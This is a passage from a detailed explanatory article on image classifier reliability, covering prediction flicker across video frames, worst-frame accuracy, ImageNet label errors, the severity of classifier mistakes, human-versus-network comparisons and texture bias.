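Gu and colleagues tested whether six training techniques would help further, trying 25 settings for each. These included adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network on adversarially altered pictures and pushes its scores for each one towards those for the original, and weight decay, which penalises large weights. No technique improved all 12 designs. For individual networks, they report gains of 0.8 to 1.3 points.

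#### Artificial distortions as a stand-in

Labelled video is expensive, so it would be convenient if artificial distortions of photographs could predict how much a network flickers. Gu and colleagues tested ten distortions, each at five strengths, and computed the correlation between robustness to each distortion and robustness to neighbouring frames, over the 24 networks:

| Distortion | Correlation with robustness on video |
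|---|---|
| Small shift of the picture | 0.97 |
| Saturation | 0.96 |
| Hue | 0.95 |
| Brightness | 0.93 |
| Contrast | 0.77 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.65 |
| Shot noise | 0.59 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.50 |
| JPEG compression | 0.40 |
| Pixelation | −0.10 |

They concluded that small shifts and colour changes are good proxies. I would be wary of the colour result, though

Half of the 24 networks were trained from scratch and were clearly less accurate than the rest. The more accurate networks did better on both video and colour changes, so accuracy alone could produce much of the correlation between the two. Taori and colleagues rechecked this on their much larger testbed and found only a weak correlation between robustness to colour distortions and stability across frames.

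#### Flicker and adversarial examples

Gu and colleagues also asked whether flickering frames are a kind of natural adversarial example. By a common definition, an adversarial change may alter no pixel value by more than 16, on a scale from 0 to 255. In 10,000 pairs of frames 66 milliseconds apart, the largest change in any pixel value averaged 213. Only 1.6% of the pairs were within the limit of 16. Among the pairs where the anchor was right and the neighbour wrong, the share was below 0.01%. (The abstract gives a more cautious 99.9% outside the limit.)

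Frames that look the same can differ greatly by this measure because it depends only on the pixel that changes most. When the edge between a black jacket and a white wall moves by one pixel, some values change by nearly the full 255, but no viewer notices. So a network could withstand every adversarial change of up to 16, and its predictions could still flicker on ordinary video.

### Getting every frame right

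Shankar and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the classifier has to be right about every frame in a run. Each run was one anchor frame from a video, plus up to ten frames before it and ten after it. At 30 frames per second, the furthest frame is again a third of a second from the anchor.

Neighbouring frames don't always look alike, since a fast camera pan can change the whole image within a few frames. Four expert reviewers therefore checked 71,660 pairs of anchor and neighbouring frames. They rejected a pair if the motion, the background or the blur had changed significantly, or if a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face, was visible in only one of the frames. They looked at one pair at a time because people who watch a whole sequence can miss large changes. They then reviewed the doubtful pairs together and kept only those that a majority considered similar.

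The reviewers kept about 81% of the pairs, which left 3,139 frame sets with a median of 20 similar neighbouring frames each. The 1,109 sets from ImageNet-Vid form a test called ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and the 2,030 from YouTube form YTBB-Robust. The reviewers also corrected the labels of 834 YouTube anchor frames, or 41% of those they accepted, mostly because the frame showed a second listed object that nobody had recorded.

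For anchors $a_1, \dots, a_n$ with correct labels $y_i$, let $N_k(a_i)$ be the similar frames within $k$ frames of $a_i$. Worst-frame accuracy is then

$$A_{\text{worst}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{b \,\in\, N_k(a_i)} \ell\big(f(b), y_i\big)$$

where $\ell$ is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one. The maximum is 1 as soon as one frame is wrong, so a single bad frame costs as much as twenty. The literature calls this measure pm-k, for "plus or minus $k$ frames", and $k$ is 10 here.

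A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet got 67.5% of the anchors right on ImageNet-Vid-Robust but only 52.5% of the sets, a drop of 15.0 points. On YTBB-Robust, its accuracy fell from 57.0% to 43.8%, a drop of 13.2 points. Dividing each drop by the anchor accuracy gives a rough estimate of how often the model misclassified at least one similar neighbour of an anchor it got right, which was more than a fifth of the time on both datasets.

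All 45 classifiers that the preprint lists for ImageNet-Vid-Robust lost accuracy, by 12.6 to 20.4 points. In the abstract, Shankar and colleagues give median drops of 16 points for ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10 for YTBB-Robust, but the medians of the full lists are 17.0 and 14.9. The 10-point figure is hard to explain, because only three of the 60 networks listed for YTBB-Robust lost less than 11 points, and two of those had been fine-tuned on YouTube frames.

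### Why one study finds 3 points and the other 15

The two studies' accuracy drops differ mainly because, as Shankar and colleagues point out, Gu and colleagues tested one neighbour at a time, whereas worst-frame accuracy gives the classifier about 20 chances to fail. The choice of frames doesn't explain the difference, since both teams looked at frames within about a third of a second, and YTBB-Robust shares some anchors with Gu and colleagues' test. Human review can't explain it either, because removing dissimilar frames should make the drop smaller, and the study with the review found the larger drop.

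Suppose a classifier is right about 99% of frames and its errors are independent, so that the result on one frame tells us nothing about the next. The probability that it gets all of 20 frames right is

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

A 1% error rate per frame has become an 18% error rate per set. Now suppose instead that the errors come in blocks, so that the classifier gets either all 20 frames in a set right or all 20 wrong. It still gets 99% of frames right, but now it also gets 99% of sets right.

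Real networks are between these extremes, and much closer to the blocks. On YTBB-Robust, a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on YouTube frames got 91.4% of the anchors right. With independent errors, it would get only $0.914^{20}$, or 17%, of the sets right, but it got 82.0%. Most of its errors must fall in the same sets, where the object is hard to recognise throughout.

A rough calculation can check whether the two studies are compatible. If a fine-tuned network classifies 100 anchor frames correctly, each with 20 neighbours, and gets 3% of the neighbours wrong, that makes 60 wrong frames. Based on the fine-tuned ResNet-50, about 10 of the 100 sets would contain an error, so an affected set would average about six wrong frames out of 20. The estimate is rough because the two percentages come from different networks and samples, but it suggests that when the label goes wrong, it often stays wrong for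 several frames.

### What further training does about flicker

Shankar and colleagues tested several kinds of training that might reduce flicker. In the table, the drop is the difference between the two accuracies, which in a few cases doesn't match the paper's published figure. The last column divides the drop by the anchor accuracy.

| Test and network | Anchor accuracy | Worst-frame accuracy | Drop in points | Drop as share of anchor accuracy |
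|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet-Vid-Robust** | | | | |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 67.5% | 52.5% | 15.0 | 22% |
| ResNet-50, trained with JPEG distortions | 68.8% | 53.2% | 15.6 | 23% |
| ResNeXt-101, adversarial training | 54.3% | 40.8% | 13.5 | 25% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on video | 80.8% | 65.7% | 15.1 | 19% |
| ResNet-152, fine-tuned on video | 84.8% | 70.2% | 14.6 | 17% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on worst frames | 36.2% | 29.8% | 6.4 | 18% |
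| **YTBB-Robust** | | | | |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 57.0% | 43.8% | 13.2 | 23% |
| ResNet-50, trained with JPEG distortions | 62.3% | 45.7% | 16.6 | 27% |
| ResNeXt-101, adversarial training | 53.6% | 43.2% | 10.4 | 19% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on video | 91.4% | 82.0% | 9.4 | 10% |
| ResNet-152, fine-tuned on video | 92.9% | 84.7% | 8.2 | 9% |

Fine-tuning on video raised accuracy by 13.3 points on the ImageNet-Vid anchors and by 34.4 on the YouTube ones. The drop from flicker shrank from 13.2 to 9.4 points on YouTube but stayed at about 15 on ImageNet-Vid. So fine-tuning mainly reduces the accuracy lost in going from photographs to video frames, and its effect on flicker depends on the collection and the measure used. Even on ImageNet-Vid, the share of right answers that didn't last fell from 22% to 19%, though with only 1,109 sets, a change that small could be partly chance.

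Shankar and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 on distorted pictures, using one distortion per network, such as noise, blur or JPEG compression. None had a smaller drop in accuracy than the plain version on either test. The approach was reasonable to try, because video compression leaves artefacts that might confuse a network.

The adversarially trained network had a smaller drop than the plain ResNet-50, but it started from a much lower accuracy and got fewer complete sets right. VGG-11, an older plain network with about the same accuracy as the adversarially trained one, is a fairer comparison. It got 57.3% of the ImageNet-Vid anchors right and lost 16.0 points, against 13.5 for the adversarially trained network. So adversarial training seems to reduce the drop by two or three points but make the network much less accurate overall.

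Taori and colleagues confirmed this on more networks, using two measures. Effective robustness compares a network's worst-frame accuracy with what its anchor accuracy predicts. If $\beta$ is the line fitted to the standard networks, it is

$$\rho(f) = A_{\text{worst}}(f) - \beta\big(A_{\text{frame}}(f)\big)$$

Relative robustness is the change in worst-frame accuracy that a technique causes compared with the same network without it. Adversarially trained networks flickered less than other networks of similar accuracy, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. But the ResNet-50 versions got fewer sets right on average than the same network without adversarial training. Their average relative robustness was −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust.

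The most direct remedy is to train on the frames the classifier gets wrong. In the 2021 version of their paper, Shankar and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on whichever neighbour of each training frame it currently handled worst. The accuracy drop shrank to 6.4 points, but anchor accuracy fell to 36.2%, less than half of what ordinary fine-tuning achieved. A small drop alone doesn't make a classifier useful, since a network that gives every image the same label has no drop at all.

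### Are the frames really alike?

Most of the accuracy drop remains when experts agree that the neighbouring frames look alike. Before the review, the fine-tuned ResNet-152 lost 16.2 points on the ImageNet-Vid frames and 10.0 on the YouTube frames. On the reviewed sets, it lost 14.6 and 8.2, so dissimilar frames and wrong labels account for less than two points of the drop on each collection. Frames further from the anchor caused more errors, both before and after the review.

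Compression may also contribute to the drop. Video files store some frames complete and others as changes relative to earlier or later frames, so quality can vary from one frame to the next. When Shankar and colleagues left out the complete frames, the drop for ResNet-152 was 14.4 points. It was 10.2 without the frames that depend only on earlier ones, and 12.2 without those that depend on both earlier and later ones. They conclude that compression isn't a significant cause. That seems a little strong given the fall from 14.6 to 10.2, but the fall is also hard to take as evidence that compression is a significant cause. Leaving out frames makes the sets smaller, which gives the classifier fewer chances to fail, and only 415 of the 1,109 anchors remained in that comparison.

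The drop didn't depend much on frame rate. It was 14.0 points for videos at 25 frames per second, 12.8 at 29 and 16.6 at 30. A few difficult categories didn't cause it either. Lions and monkeys were especially hard for the fine-tuned ResNet-152, but most categories lost accuracy, with a median drop of 14.0 points on ImageNet-Vid.

Some frames are hard for many networks, but different networks also tend to fail on different frames. Shankar and colleagues picked the neighbour in each set that the most networks got wrong, and tested every network on it. Accuracy still dropped substantially, but less than when they looked for each network's own worst frame.

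### Detectors flicker too

Object detectors draw a box around each object and label it, which might make them less easily distracted by the rest of the picture. Shankar and colleagues tested three detectors on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, replacing each anchor frame with the neighbouring frame on which the detector did worst. They scored the detectors by mean average precision (given here as a percentage), which counts a box as correct only if it has the right label and is in roughly the right place.

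| Detector | Labels and boxes, anchor → worst frame | Drop | Boxes only, anchor → worst frame | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 | 62.8 → 48.8 | 14.0 | 76.6 → 64.2 | 12.4 |
| Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 | 63.1 → 50.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 → 66.3 | 11.5 |
| R-FCN with ResNet-101 | 79.4 → 63.7 | 15.7 | 80.9 → 70.3 | 10.6 |

The two columns for boxes show how well the detector found the object, regardless of the label. These scores are higher, as expected, but they still drop by more than 10 points. So besides confusing a fox with a sheep from one frame to the next, the detectors sometimes fail to locate the object.

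Shankar and colleagues also used a detector as a classifier by taking the label of its most confident box. It got 77.6% of the anchors right and 65.4% of the sets, a drop of 12.2 points. The ordinary fine-tuned ResNet-50 dropped 15.1 points, but they consider the difference well within the margin of error.

### Later networks on the same frames

Most of the networks above date from 2012 to 2019, so the figures describe the classifiers of that time. In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), another team scored 39 networks on 23 measures of robustness, including accuracy and worst-frame accuracy on the same two video collections. Most of the measures provided little information about how the networks differed beyond what ImageNet accuracy already provided.

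In *Representation learning from videos in-the-wild*, Romijnders, Mahendran and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50s on 3.3 million YouTube videos, partly by training them to produce similar internal values for frames from the same shot. This approach looks well suited to reducing flicker. One version also used an object detector and trained the network to produce similar values for objects of the same category. They either fine-tuned the networks on ImageNet afterward or mixed ImageNet photographs into the training from the start.

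| Training | ImageNet-Vid, anchor → worst frame | Drop | YouTube, anchor → worst frame | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shots, then ImageNet | 57.9% → 36.5% | 21.4 | 58.0% → 39.9% | 18.1 |
| Shots and objects, then ImageNet | 61.7% → 43.4% | 18.3 | 60.8% → 42.3% | 18.5 |
| Shots, mixed with ImageNet | 58.7% → 41.7% | 17.0 | 49.4% → 35.4% | 14.0 |
| Shots and objects, mixed with ImageNet | 59.7% → 44.0% | 15.7 | 50.0% → 37.6% | 12.4 |

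Adding objects always raised worst-frame accuracy. But none of these networks matched the 52.5% and 43.8% that Shankar and colleagues measured for an ordinary ResNet-50, possibly because Romijnders and colleagues sampled their training videos at one frame per second, so the networks were never trained on frames as close together as those in the test. The table also contains an exception to the rule that networks that are better at classifying photographs are better on video. Adding ImageNet photographs to the shots-only network's training data raised its ImageNet accuracy from 62.6% to 73.1% but lowered its accuracy on the YouTube anchors from 58.0% to 49.4%.

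The clearest improvement came from CLIP, which Shankar and colleagues included in the 2021 version of their paper. It had been trained on far more data than the other networks, 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Without fine-tuning, its accuracy fell from 95.3% to 89.2% on ImageNet-Vid-Robust (6.1 points) and from 95.2% to 88.5% on YTBB-Robust (6.7 points), so even CLIP got at least one frame wrong in more than a tenth of the sets.

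## Is the broad category usually right, and how serious are the mistakes?

Piekniewski's impression in 2016 was that his network captured the gist of a street scene but got the details wrong. Top-1 accuracy can't test this, because it counts labelling a whippet "Italian greyhound" and labelling it "container ship" as equal mistakes. Coarse accuracy counts only the second as a mistake, because it measures the share of images on which the classifier gets the broad category right, such as dog or vehicle.

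### Scoring the broad category

ImageNet's list has no class called "dog", but one can compute a probability for it by adding up the softmax shares of all the breeds:

$$p(\text{dog}) = \sum_{k \,\in\, \text{breeds}} p_k$$

Suppose a network is shown a slim, short-haired dog. It gives whippet 0.30, Italian greyhound 0.25, Saluki 0.20, borzoi 0.12 and Ibizan hound 0.08, and the remaining 0.05 goes to classes that aren't dogs. A confidence threshold of 0.6 would hide the top label, "whippet". But the five breeds add up to 0.95, so the network is nearly certain that it is a dog. Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, split the confidence in a class into factors of this kind:

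$$p(\text{whippet}) = p(\text{dog}) \times p(\text{whippet} \mid \text{dog}) = 0.95 \times 0.316 = 0.30$$

Almost all the uncertainty is in the second factor, the choice of breed. A program that shows only the top label therefore omits some of the correct information in the network's output.

Adding up the shares in each category can also change the answer. If "tabby" gets 0.28 and six dog breeds get 0.12 each, the top label is a cat, but the dog breeds total 0.72. Most studies use only the category of the top label, so they would count this as a cat.

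Coarse accuracy also means little unless you know how broad the categories are. Of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 522 are artefacts (things people made) and 410 are organisms. Each class has the same number of images in the validation set, so a program that always answered "artefact" would be right 52% of the time.

Measuring how serious a mistake is by distance in the label hierarchy avoids having to choose one level as the broad category. Bertinetto and colleagues find the most specific WordNet category that contains both the correct class and the predicted one, and use its height above the individual classes as the severity of the mistake. The height is small for two breeds of terrier and close to the maximum for a terrier and a container ship. The number of classes in a category grows very quickly with its height, so one extra step can mean a much worse mistake.

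WordNet is organised by meaning, which is an imperfect guide to how bad a mistake is. "Goblet" and "vase" are four steps apart, although they can look much alike. Bertinetto and colleagues point out that it is better for a self-driving car to mistake a lamppost for a tree than to mistake a person for one. By WordNet distance, however, the lamppost mistake is worse, because people and trees are both organisms and lampposts are artefacts. WordNet distance can therefore help test whether a classifier gets the broad category right, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a mistake is.

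### Mistakes in the answer key

Some of a network's apparent mistakes are mistakes in ImageNet's labels. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new labels for the 50,000 validation images. Six networks proposed labels for each image. For the 24,889 images where the networks didn't all agree with the original label, five people judged which of the proposed labels applied. An image could have several correct labels, and the researchers dropped the 3,163 images that had none.

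ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.1% on the original labels to 82.9% on the new ones. The original labels matched the new ones 90.0% of the time, and the two best single networks matched them about 90.5% of the time. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a similar check of ImageNet labels that an error-finding program had not flagged. Experts found problems with 16.0% of them, usually because a second label was also correct.

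Networks can also learn the labellers' habits. More than three quarters of the pictures with a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which all have their own classes. According to Beyer and colleagues, a program that picked one of the correct labels at random would match ImageNet's label on 29.9% of the "desktop computer" pictures. The best networks matched it on 71.1%, so they must have learned which object the labellers tended to name. Learning this raises a network's benchmark score without making it better at recognising what is in a picture.

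### A panel reviews every mistake

*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examines every apparent mistake of one very accurate network, ViT-3B. This network has about 3 billion weights and is a vision transformer, a newer design that cuts a picture into patches and relates them to one another instead of sliding filters over it. Its top-1 accuracy was 89.5%. The study used about 20,000 validation images for which an earlier project had recorded several correct labels where needed. An answer counted as right if it matched any of an image's correct labels. This measure is called multi-label accuracy.

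By those labels, ViT-3B had made 676 mistakes. The five researchers reviewed them as a panel, discussing the cases they disagreed on and then voting. Some cases required research. In one picture, the network had answered "cab" for a yellow car with no other sign of being a taxi. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background and found that taxis there were the same model and had the same style of number plate.

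The panel decided that 298 of the 676 answers were correct or unclear, or that the original label was at fault. That left 378 real mistakes and raised the network's multi-label accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. The reviewers then sorted the mistakes into four categories:

| Category | Share of the 378 mistakes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained: the network confuses two similar classes | 64.0% | A wall clock labelled "sundial" |
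| Fine-grained, out-of-vocabulary: it names a class similar to an object that has none | 14.3% | A chinchilla labelled "hamster" |
| Spurious correlation: the surroundings suggest an object that isn't there | 13.8% | A desk with a monitor and a mouse, but no computer, labelled "desktop computer" |
| Non-prototypical: the object is an unusual example of its class | 7.9% | A stove labelled "hamper" |

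In 78.3% of its mistakes, ViT-3B named something similar to an object in the picture. The other two categories contain 82 mistakes, or about 0.4% of all the images, so this network nearly always got the broad category right on photographs.

The panel also graded each mistake as major or minor. A major mistake is a gross error in the sense used above, while a minor one is wrong in a subtler way. Labelling a piece of dough "jigsaw puzzle" was major. Confusing a kuvasz with a Great Pyrenees, another large white dog, was minor. The panel graded 40.7% of the mistakes, or 154, as major. (Elsewhere the paper gives 155.) As a share of all the images, that is

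$$\frac{154}{20{,}000} \approx 0.8\%$$

or about one photograph in 130. This may be slightly too low, because the panel never looked at images where the network agreed with a wrong label.

A classifier can also get the broad category right and still make a major mistake. Even if all 82 mistakes in the last two categories were major, at least 72 of the 154 major mistakes must have been confusions between similar things. For example, a sundial and a wall clock both tell the time, but few people would accept one as a label for the other.

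For some of the errors involving spurious correlations, Vasudevan and colleagues looked up the training photographs that the network represented most similarly to the misclassified picture. The network had labeled one picture of a hammer standing upright outdoors "shovel". The ten most similar training pictures all showed shovels standing upright outdoors, while no other validation picture of a hammer showed it upright or outdoors. An unusual setting can apparently be enough to make the network mislabel a tool.

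The mistakes were spread across many classes. Most pairs of confused classes came up only once or twice, and the most common pairs, such as American chameleon and green lizard, came up five times. Collecting more photographs of a handful of difficult classes would therefore prevent few of the mistakes.

The proportions were also similar on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs that another team collected by closely following ImageNet's original procedure. The panel reviewed 100 of ViT-3B's apparent mistakes on these photographs and judged 53 to be real. Of the real mistakes, 41.5% were major.

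#### The hardest 68 images

Vasudevan and colleagues turned some of the major mistakes into a small test called ImageNet-Major, or ImageNet-M. It contains 68 images on which at least three of four strong networks made a major mistake. Since people find the right answers fairly obvious, a good classifier should get all of them right.

ViT-3B got none of the 68 images right, because the researchers had chosen them from its mistakes. The other three networks they used to select the images got 9, 19 and 24 right. Among networks not used in the selection, the best in 2022 was a fine-tuned version of CoCa, which also learns from captions, with 42 right. Most older ones, from AlexNet to the ResNets, got between 10 and 25.

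AlexNet could beat ViT-3B because the team picked the images from one network's failures, and such a set is hardest for that network and others like it. ImageNet-M can be used to check whether a new network avoids these mistakes, but like other sets of selected failures, it can't be used to estimate the error rate on ordinary photographs.

### Have the mistakes become milder?

Bertinetto and colleagues compared well-known ImageNet networks from several years and concluded that newer networks make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain are just as absurd as before. Top-1 error had fallen dramatically, while the distances between the predicted and correct classes had hardly changed.

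This also explains why the hierarchical error that the ILSVRC organisers tried didn't change their ranking. If $E$ is the share of images a network gets wrong and $S$ is the mean severity of those mistakes, the mean distance over all images is

$$D = E \times S$$

because a correct answer has a distance of zero. When $S$ is nearly the same for every network, $D$ ranks them in the same order as $E$.

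Bertinetto and colleagues then tried to reduce the severity directly. Ordinary training minimises $-\log p(\text{whippet})$, which is the sum of two penalties, one for doubting that the animal is a dog and one for doubting the breed:

$$-\log p(\text{whippet}) = -\log p(\text{dog}) - \log p(\text{whippet} \mid \text{dog})$$

In the example above, these are 0.05 and 1.15, so training mostly pushes the network to get the breed right. Their method gives less weight to the finer distinctions. When a ResNet-18 was trained this way on 608 ImageNet classes, the mean severity of its mistakes fell from 6.97 to 6.58 on a hierarchy 13 levels high, but its top-1 error rose from 31.6% to 37.2%. The mean distance over all images rose from 2.20 to 2.45, so by this measure the network was worse overall.

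The trade-off was smaller on a collection of 1,010 kinds of organism. There, a method that gives related classes a small part of the credit during training reduced the mean severity from 2.43 to 2.35, a very small improvement, while the top-1 error stayed at 44.0%.

Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about progress. They wrote a program that sorts mistakes into roughly the same categories as the human panel, and ran it on 962 networks. To identify fine-grained mistakes, they grouped classes that an untrained person could reasonably confuse into 161 superclasses. The program first removes answers that are correct under better labels. It then tests the remaining mistakes against possible explanations, from mildest to most severe, and counts any that fit none of them as model failures.

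According to Peychev and colleagues, more accurate networks make fewer mistakes, and a smaller share of those mistakes are model failures, the severe kind. For artefacts, that share fell about three times as fast once a network's multi-label accuracy passed 93%.

The disagreement with Bertinetto and colleagues may come partly from the labels. If a photograph labelled "ox" also shows a fence, the answer "fence" is correct, but the original labels count it as a severe mistake because ox and fence are far apart in WordNet. Peychev and colleagues found that missing labels like this explain up to 60% of a network's apparent mistakes, and that their share grows with accuracy. Missing labels could therefore have hidden a real decline in severity in the earlier study. That study also predates many of the most accurate networks, for which the decline is steepest.

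However, the program's severe failures differ from gross errors. Its category matched the human panel's for 73.1% of the ViT-3B mistakes that it could explain, and it left 62 of the 378 mistakes unexplained. The panel judged 154 of the same 378 to be major, so the program must have a mild or at least understandable explanation for many answers that people find obviously wrong.

Vasudevan and colleagues themselves also graded the mistakes of a second network, Greedy Soups, which was slightly more accurate than ViT-3B. It made 249 mistakes, of which 35.7%, or about 89, were major. That share is lower than ViT-3B's 40.7%, but the difference could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.20$). The number of major mistakes fell from 154 to 89, mainly because there were fewer mistakes of any kind. This number matters more to users than the share, and it falls with the total as long as the remaining mistakes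 don't get worse, and there is no sign in these studies that they do.

### Are the networks better than people?

The news reports of superhuman vision that prompted Piekniewski's test originated in a comparison with just two people. Russakovsky and colleagues had them label ImageNet test images, choosing up to five of the 1,000 classes for each. The first practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 and got 5.1% wrong. The second practised on only 100, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. GoogLeNet, the winner of the 2014 competition, got 6.8% of the first person's images wrong, more than that person did.

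In early 2015, a Microsoft team reported an error rate of 4.94% on the ImageNet challenge. Eckel, in *Microsoft Researchers’ Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone*, announced that the system had surpassed people's ability to classify the objects in the challenge. Its error rate was 0.16 percentage points lower than the human rate of 5.1%. The human rate came from one person classifying 1,500 images, so chance alone makes it uncertain by about 1.1 points in either direction, even before accounting for differences between people.

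The person and GoogLeNet also made very different kinds of mistake. Of the person's roughly 77 errors, 28 were fine-grained confusions, such as between dog breeds, and 18 happened because the person didn't realise the right class was on the list. Without those 46 errors, the person's error rate would have been about 2%. GoogLeNet made only seven fine-grained errors, but it missed 22 objects because they were small or thin, such as a quill in someone's hand. The person missed none for that reason. Piekniewski's complaint about the many dog breeds is therefore partly justified, because telling them apart takes knowledge that few people have and that is of little use on a street.

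Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, made a much more careful comparison. (Several of them also worked on the Berkeley video study.) Three of the researchers first reviewed every answer that 72 networks had given on about 40,000 images, which produced the multiple labels that Vasudevan and colleagues later used. Then five of them trained on the classes, wrote a guide to telling similar ones apart, and labelled 1,000 ImageNet images and 1,000 from ImageNetV2. The labelling took a median of 36 hours per person. The table gives multi-label accuracy:

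| | All classes | Without dogs | Objects only | Objects only, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| Best network | 95.5% | 96.0% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Least accurate person overall | 91.9% | 94.2% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Most accurate person overall | 97.3% | 98.7% | 98.8% | 97.0% |

Leaving out the dogs raised the people's accuracy by 1.9 points on average but the best network's by only about half a point. On objects, all five people beat every network. They were also 3 to 9 points better overall than the networks of early 2015, so the original claim of superhuman accuracy was premature.

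All five people missed the same ten images, nine of which showed dogs and one a monkey. All 72 networks missed the same 27, and 19 of those showed objects, including a cup and a nail. People fail mainly where the classes are hard to tell apart, but the networks also failed on everyday things that a person would recognise at once.

The people were about equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while the networks were 5 to 8 points less accurate on ImageNetV2. Both datasets consist of similar web photographs, so this distribution shift is mild compared with going from photographs to street video.

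By 2022, networks had overtaken the best of the five people on ImageNet. Vasudevan and colleagues rescored the same 1,000 images with their improved labels, and ViT-3B got 97.8%, Greedy Soups 98.6% and the best person 97.4%. The person was still ahead of Greedy Soups on objects, by 99.0% to 98.8%, but that is a difference of about one picture in roughly 590. "Superhuman" is now a fair description of the number of mistakes on this test, but it is misleading about how serious they are, since over a third of Greedy Soups' mistakes on the larger set were gross errors.

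### What this implies for video

All the studies above that graded severity used photographs, and mostly networks far more accurate than the ResNet-50 that Piekniewski used. Even on photographs, ResNet-50 identifies the broad category less reliably than ViT-3B. It got 17.5% of the object images wrong in the comparison with people. Peychev and colleagues found that fine-grained confusions account for at most half of any network's mistakes on artefacts, against up to 88% on organisms. That suggests at least 9% of ResNet-50's answers on object photographs were neither correct nor close to a correct class. Streets contain mostly artefacts, so the figure for artefacts is more relevant to them than the one for organisms.

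The video test sets in the previous section use broad categories, so their results already measure coarse accuracy. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 got only 67.5% of the ImageNet-Vid frames right. In the remaining third or so, it got the broad category wrong, not just the detail. Such a network often gets the gist, but it isn't reliable enough to tell a dog from a sheep.

The share of frames with gross errors may be less than a third, because the network may have named a real object that the video's categories leave out, such as the fence behind a dog, or the animal may have been too blurred for an obvious answer. The 40.7% from the photographs may not hold for video, because blur and odd viewpoints could produce a different mix of mistakes. To find the rate of gross errors on video, a panel would have to grade the wrong answers frame by frame, as Vasudevan and colleagues did for photographs.

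## How does ordinary footage differ from benchmark photographs?

Video frames differ from ImageNet's photographs in viewpoint, background, clutter and sharpness, among other things. Most of these differences come from how people took and chose the photographs.

### How people chose ImageNet's photographs

ImageNet's makers found pictures for each class by entering its WordNet synonyms into several image search engines. Each engine returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, so they also added words from the broader category ("whippet dog") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then voted on whether each picture showed the object. ImageNet's makers kept a picture only if a convincing majority voted yes.

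Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the competition's test images and found five errors. Later reviewers found many label problems. Both findings can be true because the workers only had to confirm that the object was present, not decide whether another label was also correct.

A search for "whippet" mostly finds pictures that somebody took of a whippet, probably by pointing the camera at the dog and waiting for a clear view. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) adds that websites such as Flickr hold the photographs people want to share, so odd angles, hidden objects and bad light are less common there. The instructions encouraged workers to accept pictures with clutter or partly hidden objects, but the vote probably still removed more of the difficult pictures, since people are less likely to agree on an object they can barely make out.

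The labelled object fills 35.8% of an ImageNet photograph on average, compared with 24.1% in PASCAL VOC, an older set of photographs for testing object detectors. At an input size of 224 by 224 pixels, 35.8% is about 18,000 pixels, or a square with sides of 134 pixels. At the same input size, a cab that fills 1% of a street frame covers about 500 pixels, or a square with sides of 22 pixels.

A camera carried down a street isn't aimed at anything in particular. The edge of the frame cuts cars in half, a van hides most of a cyclist, and a single frame contains a dozen objects but gets only one label. The camera also moves while the shutter is open, which blurs the picture, and compression then discards some of the remaining fine detail.

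### A cat with an elephant's skin

A network can learn to name an object from any pattern that accompanies it in the training photographs. If one pattern is enough, training does little to make the network learn others. The training penalty, $-\log p_y$, changes with the correct class's score $s_y$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial s_y} = p_y - 1$$

Once the fur alone gives "tabby" a share of 0.99, this rate is only −0.01, so also learning the outline of a cat would reduce the network's loss very little.

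Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested what happens when outline and texture disagree. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, to give a photograph of a cat the texture of elephant skin. ResNet-50 had labelled the original photograph "tabby" with 71.1% confidence and a patch of elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 81.4%. It labelled the combined image "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence, and its next two guesses were a lemur and a black swan.

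A simplified network with two classes shows how this can happen. Suppose that cat fur adds 5 to the score for "tabby" and a cat's outline adds 2, and that elephant skin and an elephant's outline do the same for "Indian elephant". An ordinary cat then scores 7 for "tabby" and 0 for "Indian elephant", which gives "tabby" a confidence of 0.999. An ordinary elephant gets its own label with the same confidence. For the cat with elephant skin, the scores are 2 for "tabby" and 5 for "Indian elephant", so

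$$p(\text{Indian elephant}) = \frac{e^5}{e^5 + e^2} = \frac{148.4}{155.8} \approx 0.95$$

This network would get every ordinary photograph of a cat or an elephant right, so its test score would not reveal the problem. It would even correctly label a cat half hidden behind a sofa, because some fur is still visible. In typical scenes the cues indicate the same class, and the label is sensible. When the cues conflict, the network outputs the class usually associated with the stronger one. That class may have nothing to do with the object, so the error can be absurd instead of slight. Global average pooling makes such mistakes easier, because patches of elephant skin count wherever they are, even inside the outline of a cat.

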